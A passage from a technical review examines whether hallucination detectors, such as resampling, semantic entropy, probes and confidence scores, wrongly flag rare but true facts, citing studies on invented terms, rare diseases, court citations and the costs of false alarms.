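Here $\hat{p}_{\text{target}}$ is the share of samples in which the model answers the target question correctly, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the same share for neighbor question $i$. Suppose a model always gives the right year for the first Hackergame and answers four neighbor questions correctly 90%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time. Its score is 0.44. If it always got one neighbor question wrong, its score would be 0.

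Among facts that a model had answered correctly every time, those with high scores were more resistant to pressure from other agents. The table compares the top and bottom 35% of facts by score:

| Model | Accuracy lost, high scores | Accuracy lost, low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

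### Isolated memories and weak ones

Calculating the neighbor score requires the right answers to the target question and all its neighbors, so it can't serve as a detector for a user who doesn't already know them. The user could instead write neighbor questions about the model's own answer and check whether its replies are consistent, but a well-learned falsehood might pass. Slocum and colleagues trained models on thousands of false documents, and the models produced supporting details in defense of the false claims.

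Xu and colleagues interpret a low score as "brittle belief", meaning that the model has memorized an isolated fact and can't connect it to anything else. But an isolated fact may still be true. For example, a model may have learned the year of the first Hackergame from a page with no other information about the contest. A low score would then show that the model knows little else about Hackergame, which is no reason to think the year is wrong.

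The mathematical argument for the score doesn't support reading it as a measure of truth. The argument assumes that a model answers the target question correctly about as often from an isolated memory as from a coherent understanding of the subject. Under that assumption, knowing which of the two a model has doesn't help predict whether its answer is right. Xu and colleagues also warn that favoring facts with high scores could marginalize specialized and long-tail knowledge.

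They also had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rate the facts for popularity from 1 to 10. The median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones. This suggests that a model's correct answers change more easily under pressure when the facts are obscure, even if it gives those answers every time without pressure. But DeepSeek's ratings are not counts of how often the facts appear in the training data. DeepSeek also rated the low-scoring facts as more difficult, so obscurity may not be the cause.

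Developers can train a model to be more stable. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had mostly got wrong and trained it on reworded questions and answers until its accuracy reached 92.4%, but its accuracy under pressure was only 30.9%. They then made two copies of this model. They kept one copy fixed and gave it each question alone. They gave the other copy the same question after a related passage or unrelated web text, and trained it to match the fixed copy's probabilities. This raised accuracy under pressure to 60.6%.

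This procedure does not depend on the answers being true, so if the fixed copy had learned a falsehood, the training would have made that more stable too. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the method to protect false information from correction. A detector that uses resistance to pressure as a sign of truth would be less useful on a model trained this way.

### Facts that a model recalls only some of the time

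Ordinary resampling doesn't put a model under pressure, but its answers can still vary if it has stored a true fact and can't reliably recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested whether wording affects recall by comparing questions close to the original Wikipedia text with more natural ones. Across 104 statistical comparisons, they found no significant difference in overall recall, though individual answers may still have changed.

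GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but only 74% when the question reversed it. For example, if the text mentions the band Oasis before the club where it played its first gig, the reversed question names the club and asks for the band. When given a list of options, most models did at least as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. A detector that checks answers by reversing the question may therefore wrongly flag a correct answer, even though the model has stored the fact and could recognize it.

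Reasoning before answering helps most where recall is weakest. In Gemini-3-Pro, it narrowed the gap in recall between popular and rare facts from 21.4 to 12.5 percentage points. In models built for reasoning, it also raised the share of correct samples for a given question, even though longer responses might be expected to vary more. These models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Letting a model reason before each sample should therefore reduce false alarms on stored facts more than it hides gaps in knowledge.

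Reasoning is less dependable when the prompt contains misleading text. In Xu and colleagues' tests, asking Qwen2.5-32B to reason step by step increased its loss of accuracy on low-scoring facts from 25.7% to 31.6%. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually helped, and it reduced Qwen3-30B's loss on such facts from 28.8% to 16.0%.

### Unfamiliar statements and conflicting sources

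A model may also stop accepting a fact when text that doesn't contradict it is added to the prompt. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions after adding 100 other statements to the start of the prompt. Some of these came from fiction that was probably in the models' training data, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used newly invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

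Each figure below is the share of previously accepted true statements that a model no longer accepted, given as the median across models. The ranges cover two versions of each kind of added statement.

| Subject | After fictional statements | After newly invented statements |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 17–27% | 51–53% |
| Word definitions | 29–34% | 49–67% |

Some of the models may have misinterpreted the task. The researchers counted "neither true nor false" as a rejection, and after 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model might classify the next sentence as another of these.

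Dies and colleagues also retrained probes with the fictional or invented statements labeled as true, then tested them on hidden states from the true statements alone. The probes rejected fewer than 8% of the true statements they had accepted before retraining. The hidden states came from statements without misleading context, so this result doesn't show that hidden states resist it.

This experiment varied how familiar the added text was, not how familiar the true facts were. An exploratory analysis addresses rare facts more directly. With help from a language model, the researchers grouped the rejected statements by theme. Rare or obscure concepts were a theme for 15 of the 21 models, and technical terms were a theme for 12. But these themes don't show whether models rejected statements about rare concepts more often than other statements.

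In some cases, an answer should vary. Pan and colleagues built their test from questions on which published sources disagree. Some sources say Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27. A model that gave each date in half its samples would have a semantic entropy of 1 bit. Only one date can be right, but the variation would reflect the sources' disagreement rather than a guess.

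The best of the 32 models tested, Kimi-K3, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the 1,094 questions and only some of them to another 45.3%. These figures describe individual responses, so they don't measure how often a model would switch between accounts if asked again. A detector would rate a model that always gave the same date as more reliable than one that alternated between dates, even though the consistent model conveyed less of what the sources report.

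### Whether rare truths set off more false alarms

A detector based on resampling will flag rare truths more often than common ones if the model gives the right answer in a smaller share of its samples for rare facts. Suppose a detector takes ten samples and flags a question unless at least eight agree, and that the model's wrong answers rarely match each other. If the model gives the right answer to a question about a common fact 95% of the time, the detector will flag that question about 1% of the time. If the model gives the right answer to a question about a rare fact 60% of the time, the detector will flag it 83% of the time, even though the right answer will nearly always be the most common one. Requiring only five to agree would cut this to 17%, but more false answers would pass.

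Calderon and colleagues' results make such a difference likely, because Gemini-3-Pro recalled its stored rare facts less reliably than its stored popular ones. But the recall rates can't be converted into false alarm rates. A detector raises a false alarm only when the answer it checks is right, and a model that failed a recall question may have answered correctly in three of eight samples or in none.

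DeepSeek's popularity ratings and the themes among rejected statements support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence because both come from tests with deliberately misleading or strange context. None of these studies grouped correct answers by how often each fact occurs in the training data and measured the false alarm rate in each group, which would settle the matter. It is reasonable to expect resampling to flag rare truths disproportionately, but the size of the effect is unclear and probably depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering.

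### False answers that a pattern keeps stable

Models can repeat a false answer because it follows a pattern in their training data. If most people in the data with surnames ending in "-kov" were born in Russia, a model may consistently give Russia as the birthplace of an unknown person with such a surname. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random, so a higher $\rho$ made the pattern stronger.

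They trained small models on 10,000 of these people and tested several detectors, including ones based on output probabilities, attention and hidden states. Some worked well when surnames provided no information, but most performed poorly when $\rho$ was 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as the pattern grew stronger. The models refused fewer questions about unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't solve the problem.

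Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler learner, one that fits a smooth function exactly through all its training examples. Every correct label is +1 or −1, and the learner's confidence is the size of its output. In some regions, 99% of the examples have the same label. In another region, half are +1 and half are −1, with no pattern, so the learner can only memorize them. Given enough data and some technical conditions, its confidence is roughly as follows:

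| | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Where there is a pattern | 1 | 0.98 |
| Where there is no pattern | 1 | 0 |

When there is a pattern, the learner is almost as confident about new examples as about those it has seen. The researchers count confident answers about new examples as hallucinations, although 99% of them would be right in this setting. The theorem therefore shows that confidence can't distinguish memory from inference, which is different from distinguishing truth from falsehood.

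The region without a pattern is the closest counterpart to isolated facts, and here confidence separates memorized examples from guesses almost perfectly. This separation disappears if training includes a penalty that discourages exact fitting, because the learner then doesn't fit the isolated examples and its confidence no longer distinguishes them from examples it hasn't seen. So in this idealized setting, a rare truth resembles a guess only when the learner has failed to memorize it. The result doesn't directly apply to language models, because they don't fit every rare fact exactly.

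For existing models, nobody can set $\rho$, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models each question ten times and took the majority answer. They then calculated the overlap between articles that mention the things in the question, $Q$, and those that mention the things in the answer, $A$:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both } Q \text{ and } A}{\text{articles that mention } Q \text{ or } A \text{ or both}}$$

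If 50 articles mention the subject of a question, 30 mention the answer and 16 mention both, then 64 articles mention at least one, and the overlap is 16/64, or 0.25. Self-consistency and the models' own confidence ratings rose with the overlap. The researchers tested other detectors on the two smaller models, and most were barely better than guessing on the questions with the highest overlap.

A rare fact can score very low on this measure. If one article says that an obscure painter was born in Florence, and 20,000 articles mention Florence, the overlap is only 0.00005. If correct answers with low overlap are also less consistent, a stability-based detector will tend to wrongly flag them. Wang and colleagues didn't report results separately for correct answers about obscure subjects, so their data are only weak evidence of this.

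### Small disturbances inside the model

A confident falsehood might be stable on the surface but easier to disturb inside the model. In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) looked for this difference in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Okutomi added slight random noise to the lists of numbers that represent a question's words, 40 times per question, and measured how far the hidden state at the last token moved relative to the size of the noise.

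The hidden states moved slightly more for confident wrong answers than for confident right ones, by 2.2% in Llama, 6.1% in a DeepSeek model and 0.4% in Qwen. Okutomi had decided to treat any difference within 10% as too small to matter. The Llama and Qwen results met that standard even after allowing for sampling error, but the DeepSeek result was inconclusive because its uncertainty range extended to 13.2%. The test measured how far the hidden states moved on yes-or-no questions, not whether the answers changed, so it rules out only a large difference in that movement.

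Okutomi also tried asking a model to check its own uncertainty. On 532 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4.1-mini gave confident wrong answers to 21.1% when it had to answer and 6.4% when a prompt told it to criticize its judgment and abstain if necessary. But its correct answers also fell, from 63.9% to 38.5% of the questions, so it gave about 135 fewer correct answers while avoiding about 78 confident errors.

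### How many errors repeat

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, counted how often false answers repeat. They took questions from three standard collections, including PopQA, and sampled three answers to each from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. If none of the three was right, they classified the error as consistent when at least two agreed, and as varying otherwise. One model, LLaDA, answered "baseball" all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, but the right answer is football.

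Consistent errors made up 59% to 77% of all errors for Qwen2.5, 62% to 67% for Llama 3.1 and 65% to 77% for LLaDA, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. These shares depend on how the researchers judged whether two answers agreed. They first compared the words in the answers. When they instead tested whether each answer implied the other, as semantic entropy does, 15% to 47% of the errors changed category, and the share of consistent errors fell in every case. Some of those errors may not have been false statements. In one of the paper's examples of a consistent error, Llama answered three times that it couldn't determine which cathedral the question meant.

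A detector that measured disagreement among the three samples had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for varying errors, but only 0.34 to 0.55 for consistent ones. A single overall figure can hide this difference. It is an average of the two AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind of error is, as the results for PopQA show:

| | Llama 3.1 | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are consistent | 65% | 16% |
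| AUROC for consistent errors | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| AUROC for varying errors | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| AUROC for all errors | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The detector does better on Llama than on Dream for both kinds of error, but its overall score is higher on Dream because a smaller share of Dream's errors are consistent.

Darshan and colleagues point out that much of the gap between the two kinds of error is circular, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a detector that measures agreement. When they instead measured how much the full responses varied in words or meaning, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. In a stricter test on LLaDA, they used nine samples to sort the errors and nine others to score them. The gap persisted on two of the collections but nearly vanished on PopQA, the one designed to include obscure subjects. That test had only 50 questions per collection, so its evidence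 about rare facts is weak.

Whether a wrong answer is repeated depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. In 181 of these, LLaDA's errors were consistent and Dream's varied, while the reverse happened in only 17. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA named *Bleak House* three times, and Dream gave three different wrong answers. Comparing models could therefore expose some errors that resampling one model would miss, but it would also cast doubt on any rare fact that only one of the models had learned.

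The popularity of the subject doesn't explain which errors repeat, either. On PopQA, popularity had an AUROC of 0.41 for picking out the consistent errors, so if anything, these errors were slightly more often about less popular subjects. Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations are mostly about popular people, but a model can also repeat a guess about someone obscure when one answer seems much likelier than the rest. For example, it might keep answering baseball for an athlete with a Japanese name. In *The Alignment Paradox*, most confident errors likewise came from questions about obscure subjects. A model that gives the same answer every time may therefore not have stored a rare fact.

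## Evidence from medicine, law and science

Doctors, lawyers and scientists often need facts that few documents contain, so models' trouble with rare facts should be easy to find in these fields. But it is hard to know which specialist facts are rare for a particular model. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about things that don't exist, which no model can have learned.

### Invented terms and rare real ones

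*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) presents a collection of 62,411 invented terms and names. The terms imitate medical, scientific and legal vocabulary, and the names imitate those of events, places and creative works. A program made each term by replacing half the words in a real one with other words or with blends of two words, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It made each name by attaching a word or phrase to a common pattern, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human", which sounds like a conference.

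To check that these things didn't exist, they searched Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each term in four capitalizations. They discarded the 28% that appeared even once. A term can exist without appearing in Dolma, so they ran two further checks on 2,260 of the remaining items. A model with access to Google Search classified 4.6% of them as real, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma. Leaving out either group changed no result by more than 1.7 percentage points.

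Any description of an invented thing is false, which makes hallucinations easy to count. Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the whole collection of invented things. They asked whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose. Another model judged whether each response abstained, for instance by expressing doubt or asking for context. The six models treated the invented thing as real in 16% of responses when asked whether it existed, but in 33% when asked what it meant. On a smaller sample, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 6% and 42% of responses. A model can therefore reject a term when asked whether it exists and still define it for a user who assumes it is real.

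When asked what a term meant, the six models hallucinated on average for 47% of invented diseases (such as "hemophilia lymphoma"), 41% of legal terms and 36% of scientific ones. The average was only 22% for a set of mostly one-word medical inventions such as "Clutterine". Models hallucinated somewhat more often about things that looked more plausible.

Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real things. They counted a term or name as rare if it appeared in Dolma at most 15 times, and as common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across the 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two kinds of item (terms and names), the abstention rate for invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare things and 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented things, and mostly in different ways on common ones.

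This is good evidence that models behave similarly toward rare and invented things, but it doesn't show that their hidden states are the same. The correlation would be perfect even if every model abstained exactly 20 percentage points less often on rare things than on invented ones. Models can also behave identically while their hidden states differ. The Bielik models that Brzezinka tested hardly ever refused to describe an athlete, real or invented, yet probes could partly separate the obscure real names from the invented ones.

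The results also don't give a false alarm rate, because Jung and Gonen measured whether models answered questions about rare things, not whether the answers were right. None of the real legal terms they had collected was rare enough for the rare sample, so the comparison with rare things covers only medicine and science.

### Models trained for one field

A model with extra training in medicine or law might be expected to recognize a fake term from its own field. Jung and Gonen compared three such models with general models from the same families:

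| Field | General model | Hallucination rate | Specialized model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 64% | SaulLM 7B | 90% |

MedGemma did much better than its general counterpart, while BioMistral and SaulLM did worse. Because the test used only invented terms, it can't show whether MedGemma learned to recognize fakes or just declines more questions, including those about real diseases. Specialized training could also worsen results by teaching a model to write fluently about anything that sounds medical or legal, but the experiment didn't investigate the cause.

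Medical training doesn't reliably improve detectors either. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 medical exam questions from eleven specialties. Semantic entropy was the best detector overall, ahead of several based on output probabilities or the model's stated confidence. The two biomedical models didn't consistently produce better uncertainty estimates than the general ones. Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, answered only about half of the obstetrics and gynecology questions correctly, but semantic entropy separated its right and wrong answers better than any other model's.

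Five of the eleven specialties were less common ones, such as occupational therapy and clinical laboratory science. Llama-3.1-70B scored higher in four of them (87% to 93%) than in the six common specialties (75% to 85%). In the fifth, speech and language pathology, every model did little better than chance. A field with few practitioners can still have well-known facts, so results by specialty are a poor substitute for results by rarity, which Testoni and Calixto don't report.

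### Three causes of poor results

If a detector flags most of a model's answers about rare diseases, the model may never have stored the facts. Or it may have stored them, but the detector flags them anyway, perhaps because the answers vary or the familiarity signal is weak. The field's wording may also distort the detector's scores. A detector developed on general trivia may give a high suspicion score to an abbreviation that every doctor uses, even when the fact is in every textbook.

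These causes call for different tests. A researcher can check whether the model has stored a fact by using the original passage as a cue, as Calderon and colleagues did. The researcher can check whether wording is the problem by rewriting the answer in plainer language or retraining the detector on examples from the field. If the model has stored the fact and the detector still flags it after these changes, the detector is probably flagging it because it is rare. The studies that follow don't combine these tests, so their results can suggest that one cause is more likely than another but can't establish which is responsible.

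### Rare diseases

The clearest results by rarity come from Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They gave models lists of patients' findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for the five likeliest diseases, with a confidence rating for each. The sample contained 2,000 real patients, of whom 939 had an ultra-rare disease, meaning one that affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000. The table shows how often the model's first choice was right:

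| Models | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| Three versions of DeepSeek-V4 | 41–50% | 16–22% |

When a model is so seldom right, there is little for a detector to save. If a model is right in a share $p$ of cases and a detector lets through a share $c$ of its answers, then

$$\text{accuracy of the answers let through} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

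Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered correctly about 4.3% of the time on ultra-rare diseases. If a detector let through a tenth of the model's answers, at most 43% of those would be correct, even if it caught every correct one.

The model's confidence detected wrong diagnoses well by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.90. Its most confident answers made up 16% of the total, and 16% of those were right. These figures imply that accepting only the most confident answers would reject about 40% of the correct diagnoses and accept about 14% of the wrong ones. Yet five out of six accepted diagnoses would be wrong, because wrong diagnoses far outnumbered correct ones overall. The 40% figure is very approximate, since the model gave only about 40 correct diagnoses of ultra-rare diseases. Confidence worked much less well for some of the other small models, where its AUROC was close to 0.5.

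Such low accuracy suggests that small models never stored most of what they needed. But most medical text names a disease and then lists its signs, while diagnosis starts from the signs. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled stored facts less reliably when they reversed the order of the source. Some of these small models may therefore have stored a disease's description without being able to get from the signs to the name, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test what the models had stored.

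They also sorted diseases by how many people have them, which isn't the same as how often the diseases appear in training data. A disease with a hundred known patients can have a large research literature. When they compared pairs of diseases that appeared about equally often in text, the gap in accuracy remained, but there were too few pairs to rule out exposure as the explanation.

The same pattern appears with a stronger model and less extreme rarity. *MoBayes* (2026) divided 49 diseases into three groups by prevalence and had GPT-5.4 act as the doctor. The model declined to give a diagnosis more often for the rarest group, but the diagnoses it did give there were still less accurate. A system that combined a language model with a table linking symptoms to diseases did about equally well on common and rare diseases, which suggests that missing or inaccessible knowledge caused much of GPT-5.4's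 difficulty with the rare ones.

### Famous and obscure court cases

In law, the standard early evidence is *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested four models on random cases from every level of the US federal courts. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what it had decided. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did better on prominent cases, newer cases and those from better-known jurisdictions. Their confidence matched their accuracy poorly unless the researchers recalibrated it afterwards.

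Later models make fewer errors of this kind, but the decline hasn't been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or had a different name. The rate of false citations fell from about 25% with the GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% with the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. These rates aren't comparable with those from Dahl and colleagues, who chose the cases themselves, because a model drafting a document can choose cases it knows.

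The newer models also cited more obscure cases. Half of the cases that the GPT-3.5 models cited had more than 500 citations elsewhere, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. GPT-4o still made far fewer errors, so a case's obscurity is a weaker sign of falsehood for that model than it would have been for GPT-3.5. A detector tuned on the older models would be too likely to flag little-cited cases from the newer ones as false.

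Frequency may also explain why language models cited Japanese statutes more accurately than precedents in one study. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) examined bar exam essays by OpenAI's o3 and two other models, and found that 66.9% of references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes. Lawyers quote the same statutory articles repeatedly, while most court decisions attract little discussion. But the study didn't count how often each source appears in text or test a detector.

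### Real cases that checkers reject

Liu and colleagues also tested models as citation checkers, this time measuring both missed errors and false alarms. They planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and let the models search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but 59% of its flags were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 63% of the errors, and 24% of its flags were wrong.

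The most relevant results for obscure facts come from 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Gemini, the weaker model, tended to treat a missing record as proof that the case was fake, while GPT-5 often looked elsewhere and verified 40 of the citations. A familiarity detector makes the same mistake as Gemini when it treats a lack of information as a sign of falsehood. However, the information here was missing from a database rather than from the model's weights, and a case can be absent from CourtListener without being rarely cited.

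Automatic checkers of medical answers also raise many false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 606 flags that a verifier had raised on answers about European heart guidelines. They confirmed 284 as hallucinations and attributed 235 to verifier errors. The other 87 involved differences between sources or guideline versions. The experts reviewed only flagged answers, so the results don't show how many errors the verifier missed. They also didn't sort the flags by how obscure the recommendation was.

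Many of the confirmed hallucinations were close to correct. In two-thirds of them, the answer gave a wrong numerical threshold or changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only a tenth involved an invented source. *MedHallu* (2025), a collection of 10,000 medical questions with hallucinated answers, likewise found that models had the most trouble detecting the false answers closest to the truth. A familiarity detector would probably not flag a wrong dose threshold for a common drug.

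Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, removed the right answer altogether. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion and asked which of several holdings (rulings on a point of law) the court was citing. In 1,670 of them, Demir swapped the right holding for a similar one from another case, so that the correct response was "none". The ten models included four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These five results show the range:

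| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was there |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it rejected more than a quarter of the right holdings. Across the four decision models, the probability of "none" separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. Demir didn't sort the cases by how often other courts cite them. The test also depends more on reading than on memory, since hiding the names and citations of cases lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. It shows how readily models choose a wrong authority, but gives little evidence on whether they reject authorities for being obscure.

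### When the wording misleads the detector

Results from *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) suggest that grouping answers by meaning matters more in medicine, where many things have several names, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". On BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions, semantic entropy, which uses this grouping, had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for entropy measured without it. On four collections from outside medicine, grouping raised the AUROC by about 0.03 or less. Both detectors were tested on the same model, so differences in wording seem to have caused much of the weaker one's trouble with biomedical questions. Neither result is broken down by how rare the facts are.

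The problem mostly disappears when a model only has to choose from given options. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* used the probability of the chosen answer to detect errors on medical licensing exams in several languages, with an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. But exams test what every doctor should know, so this is better evidence about common medical facts than about rare ones.

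The effects of wording and rarity can be hard to separate. *Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control* (2025) examined models that answer questions about medical images, and found high uncertainty where the data mixed the abbreviation "PA" with its full form, "posterior-anterior", a direction for taking X-rays. Every radiologist knows the term "PA", but it was missing from the training examples, so it was both unusual wording and rare for that model.

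Adapting a detector to a different kind of text can introduce new problems. *Reverse Probing* (2026) looked for errors in existing clinical summaries, so it couldn't sample the summaries again. To apply semantic entropy, it had a model explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations differed. This worked poorly, but a model can explain a true sentence in ten different ways, so the poor result is weak evidence that the model lacked medical knowledge.

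Probes have a related weakness, because they depend on their training examples. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes trained on one task often failed on others, and that probes for different tasks used nearly unrelated directions. A probe trained on trivia might flag true statements about contract law as false, even if the model had learned them well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), however, proposes that some truth directions are specific to one field and others work across many. Training a probe on several fields together recovered the general directions, even where a probe trained on one field failed on another. This fits the results of Obeso and colleagues, whose probe was trained on varied subjects and did equally well on medical answers that weren't in its training data.

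According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), detectors can lose accuracy in languages with little training text because the tools they use to compare meanings are less reliable. The language model may also know less in these languages, as Brzezinka's results for Polish names suggest, and retraining a detector can't give the model the training text it lacked.

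## What the detectors cost in specialist fields

A suspicion score has no effect until someone decides how to handle answers that score above the threshold. A hospital or law firm could block them, send them to an expert or show them with a warning. When a flagged answer is true, blocking it deprives the user of it, and referral takes up an expert's time. A warning may lead the user to discard the answer, spend time checking it or start to ignore warnings.

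### When to block, refer or warn

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard treatment of this choice to Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to weigh the cost of an error against the cost of rejecting a case. Suppose an answer has a probability $q$ of being false. Passing a false answer costs $M$, blocking a true one costs $B$, and an expert check costs $R$ and always gives the right verdict. The expected costs are then

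$$\text{pass: } qM \qquad \text{block: } (1-q)B \qquad \text{refer: } R$$

If $M$ is 100, $B$ is 10 and $R$ is 2, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to pass answers with less than a 2% chance of being false, block those above 80% and refer the rest to an expert. If $M$, the loss from passing a false answer, is only 4, the system should pass everything below 50%. If $M$ is 100 and no expert is available, it should block everything above about 9%.

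A system can remove or mark a single claim or name instead of treating the answer as a whole. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested detectors on 18,785 labeled names and terms in biographies written by ChatGPT and found that methods that use context did better overall.

A warning leaves the decision to the user, so it should state what the detector found. A weak familiarity signal justifies "the model has little information about this subject", but not "this answer is probably false". *KGHaluBench* (2026) recommends that when models decline a question, they explain how to find reliable information. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the benchmark's questions.

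Most detectors produce a score rather than $q$, and the same score can imply very different probabilities. Cheang and colleagues found accuracy rates of 52% for the most popular people and 5% for the least popular. If a certain score were twice as common among false answers as among true ones in both groups, an answer with that score would have a 65% chance of being false in the first group and 97% in the second.

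### What an average false alarm rate can hide

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 90% of a system's true answers are about common facts and 10% are about rare ones. The detector flags 1% of the common truths and 41% of the rare ones:

$$0.90 \times 1\% + 0.10 \times 41\% = 5\%$$

A hospital that knows only the average rate would expect to lose one true answer in 20 to the detector, but a specialist who asks only about rare facts would lose two in five. If a rare answer is worth ten times as much as a common one, because users can easily look up the common one, the 5% of true answers that are flagged contain 22% of the value of all true answers.

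In a second invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them true, and the detector catches 70% of the falsehoods. The first column of figures uses the average false alarm rate, and the second uses the rate for rare facts. Each expert check takes ten minutes.

| | 5% false alarm rate | 41% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 140 | 140 |
| True answers flagged | 40 | 328 |
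| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 30% |
| Expert time | 30 hours | 78 hours |
| Expert time per falsehood caught | 13 minutes | 33 minutes |
| True answers that pass | 760 | 472 |
| False answers that pass | 60 | 60 |

At the higher rate, the detector still saves some work, because experts who checked 468 answers at random would find only about 94 falsehoods. But a flagged answer is only one and a half times as likely to be false as an average answer, so users have good reason to take warnings less seriously. If they ignored half of the warnings, another 70 falsehoods would get through. The share of unflagged answers that are false also rises from 7% to 11%.

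An accuracy of 80% is high for rare facts. At the 5% accuracy that Cheang and colleagues found for the least popular people, only 50 of 1,000 answers would be true. The same detector would flag about 20 of the true answers and 665 of the false ones, so 97% of its flags would be right. It would still discard 41% of the model's correct answers, and more than 90% of the answers that passed would be false. For questions like these, the organization should probably give the model documents to work from or stop using it.

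### Why a good score can still produce unequal error rates

A detector can raise more false alarms on rare truths than on common ones even if its probabilities are equally accurate for both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a calibrated score predicts a condition present in 50% of group A and 30% of group B. If the condition is "the answer is false", group A resembles rare facts because more of its answers are false. With a threshold of 0.50, the false alarm rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, and the score misses 28.2% of positive cases in group A and 52.6% in group B. No other threshold shared by both groups closes the gap in false alarm rates.

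Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 brings its error rates close to group A's, with false alarms at 26.9% and missed cases at 26.6%. But only about 54% of group B's flags are then correct, down from 68.5%.

Which error rate to equalize depends on what happens after a flag. For a screening test that leads to a second look, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most. For a decision to detain someone, it favors equal false alarm rates, because each false alarm detains a person who would not have offended. By the same reasoning, a detector that refers answers to experts should miss similar shares of falsehoods about common and rare subjects, while one that blocks answers should have similar false alarm rates for both.

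### How declining uncertain cases can widen gaps

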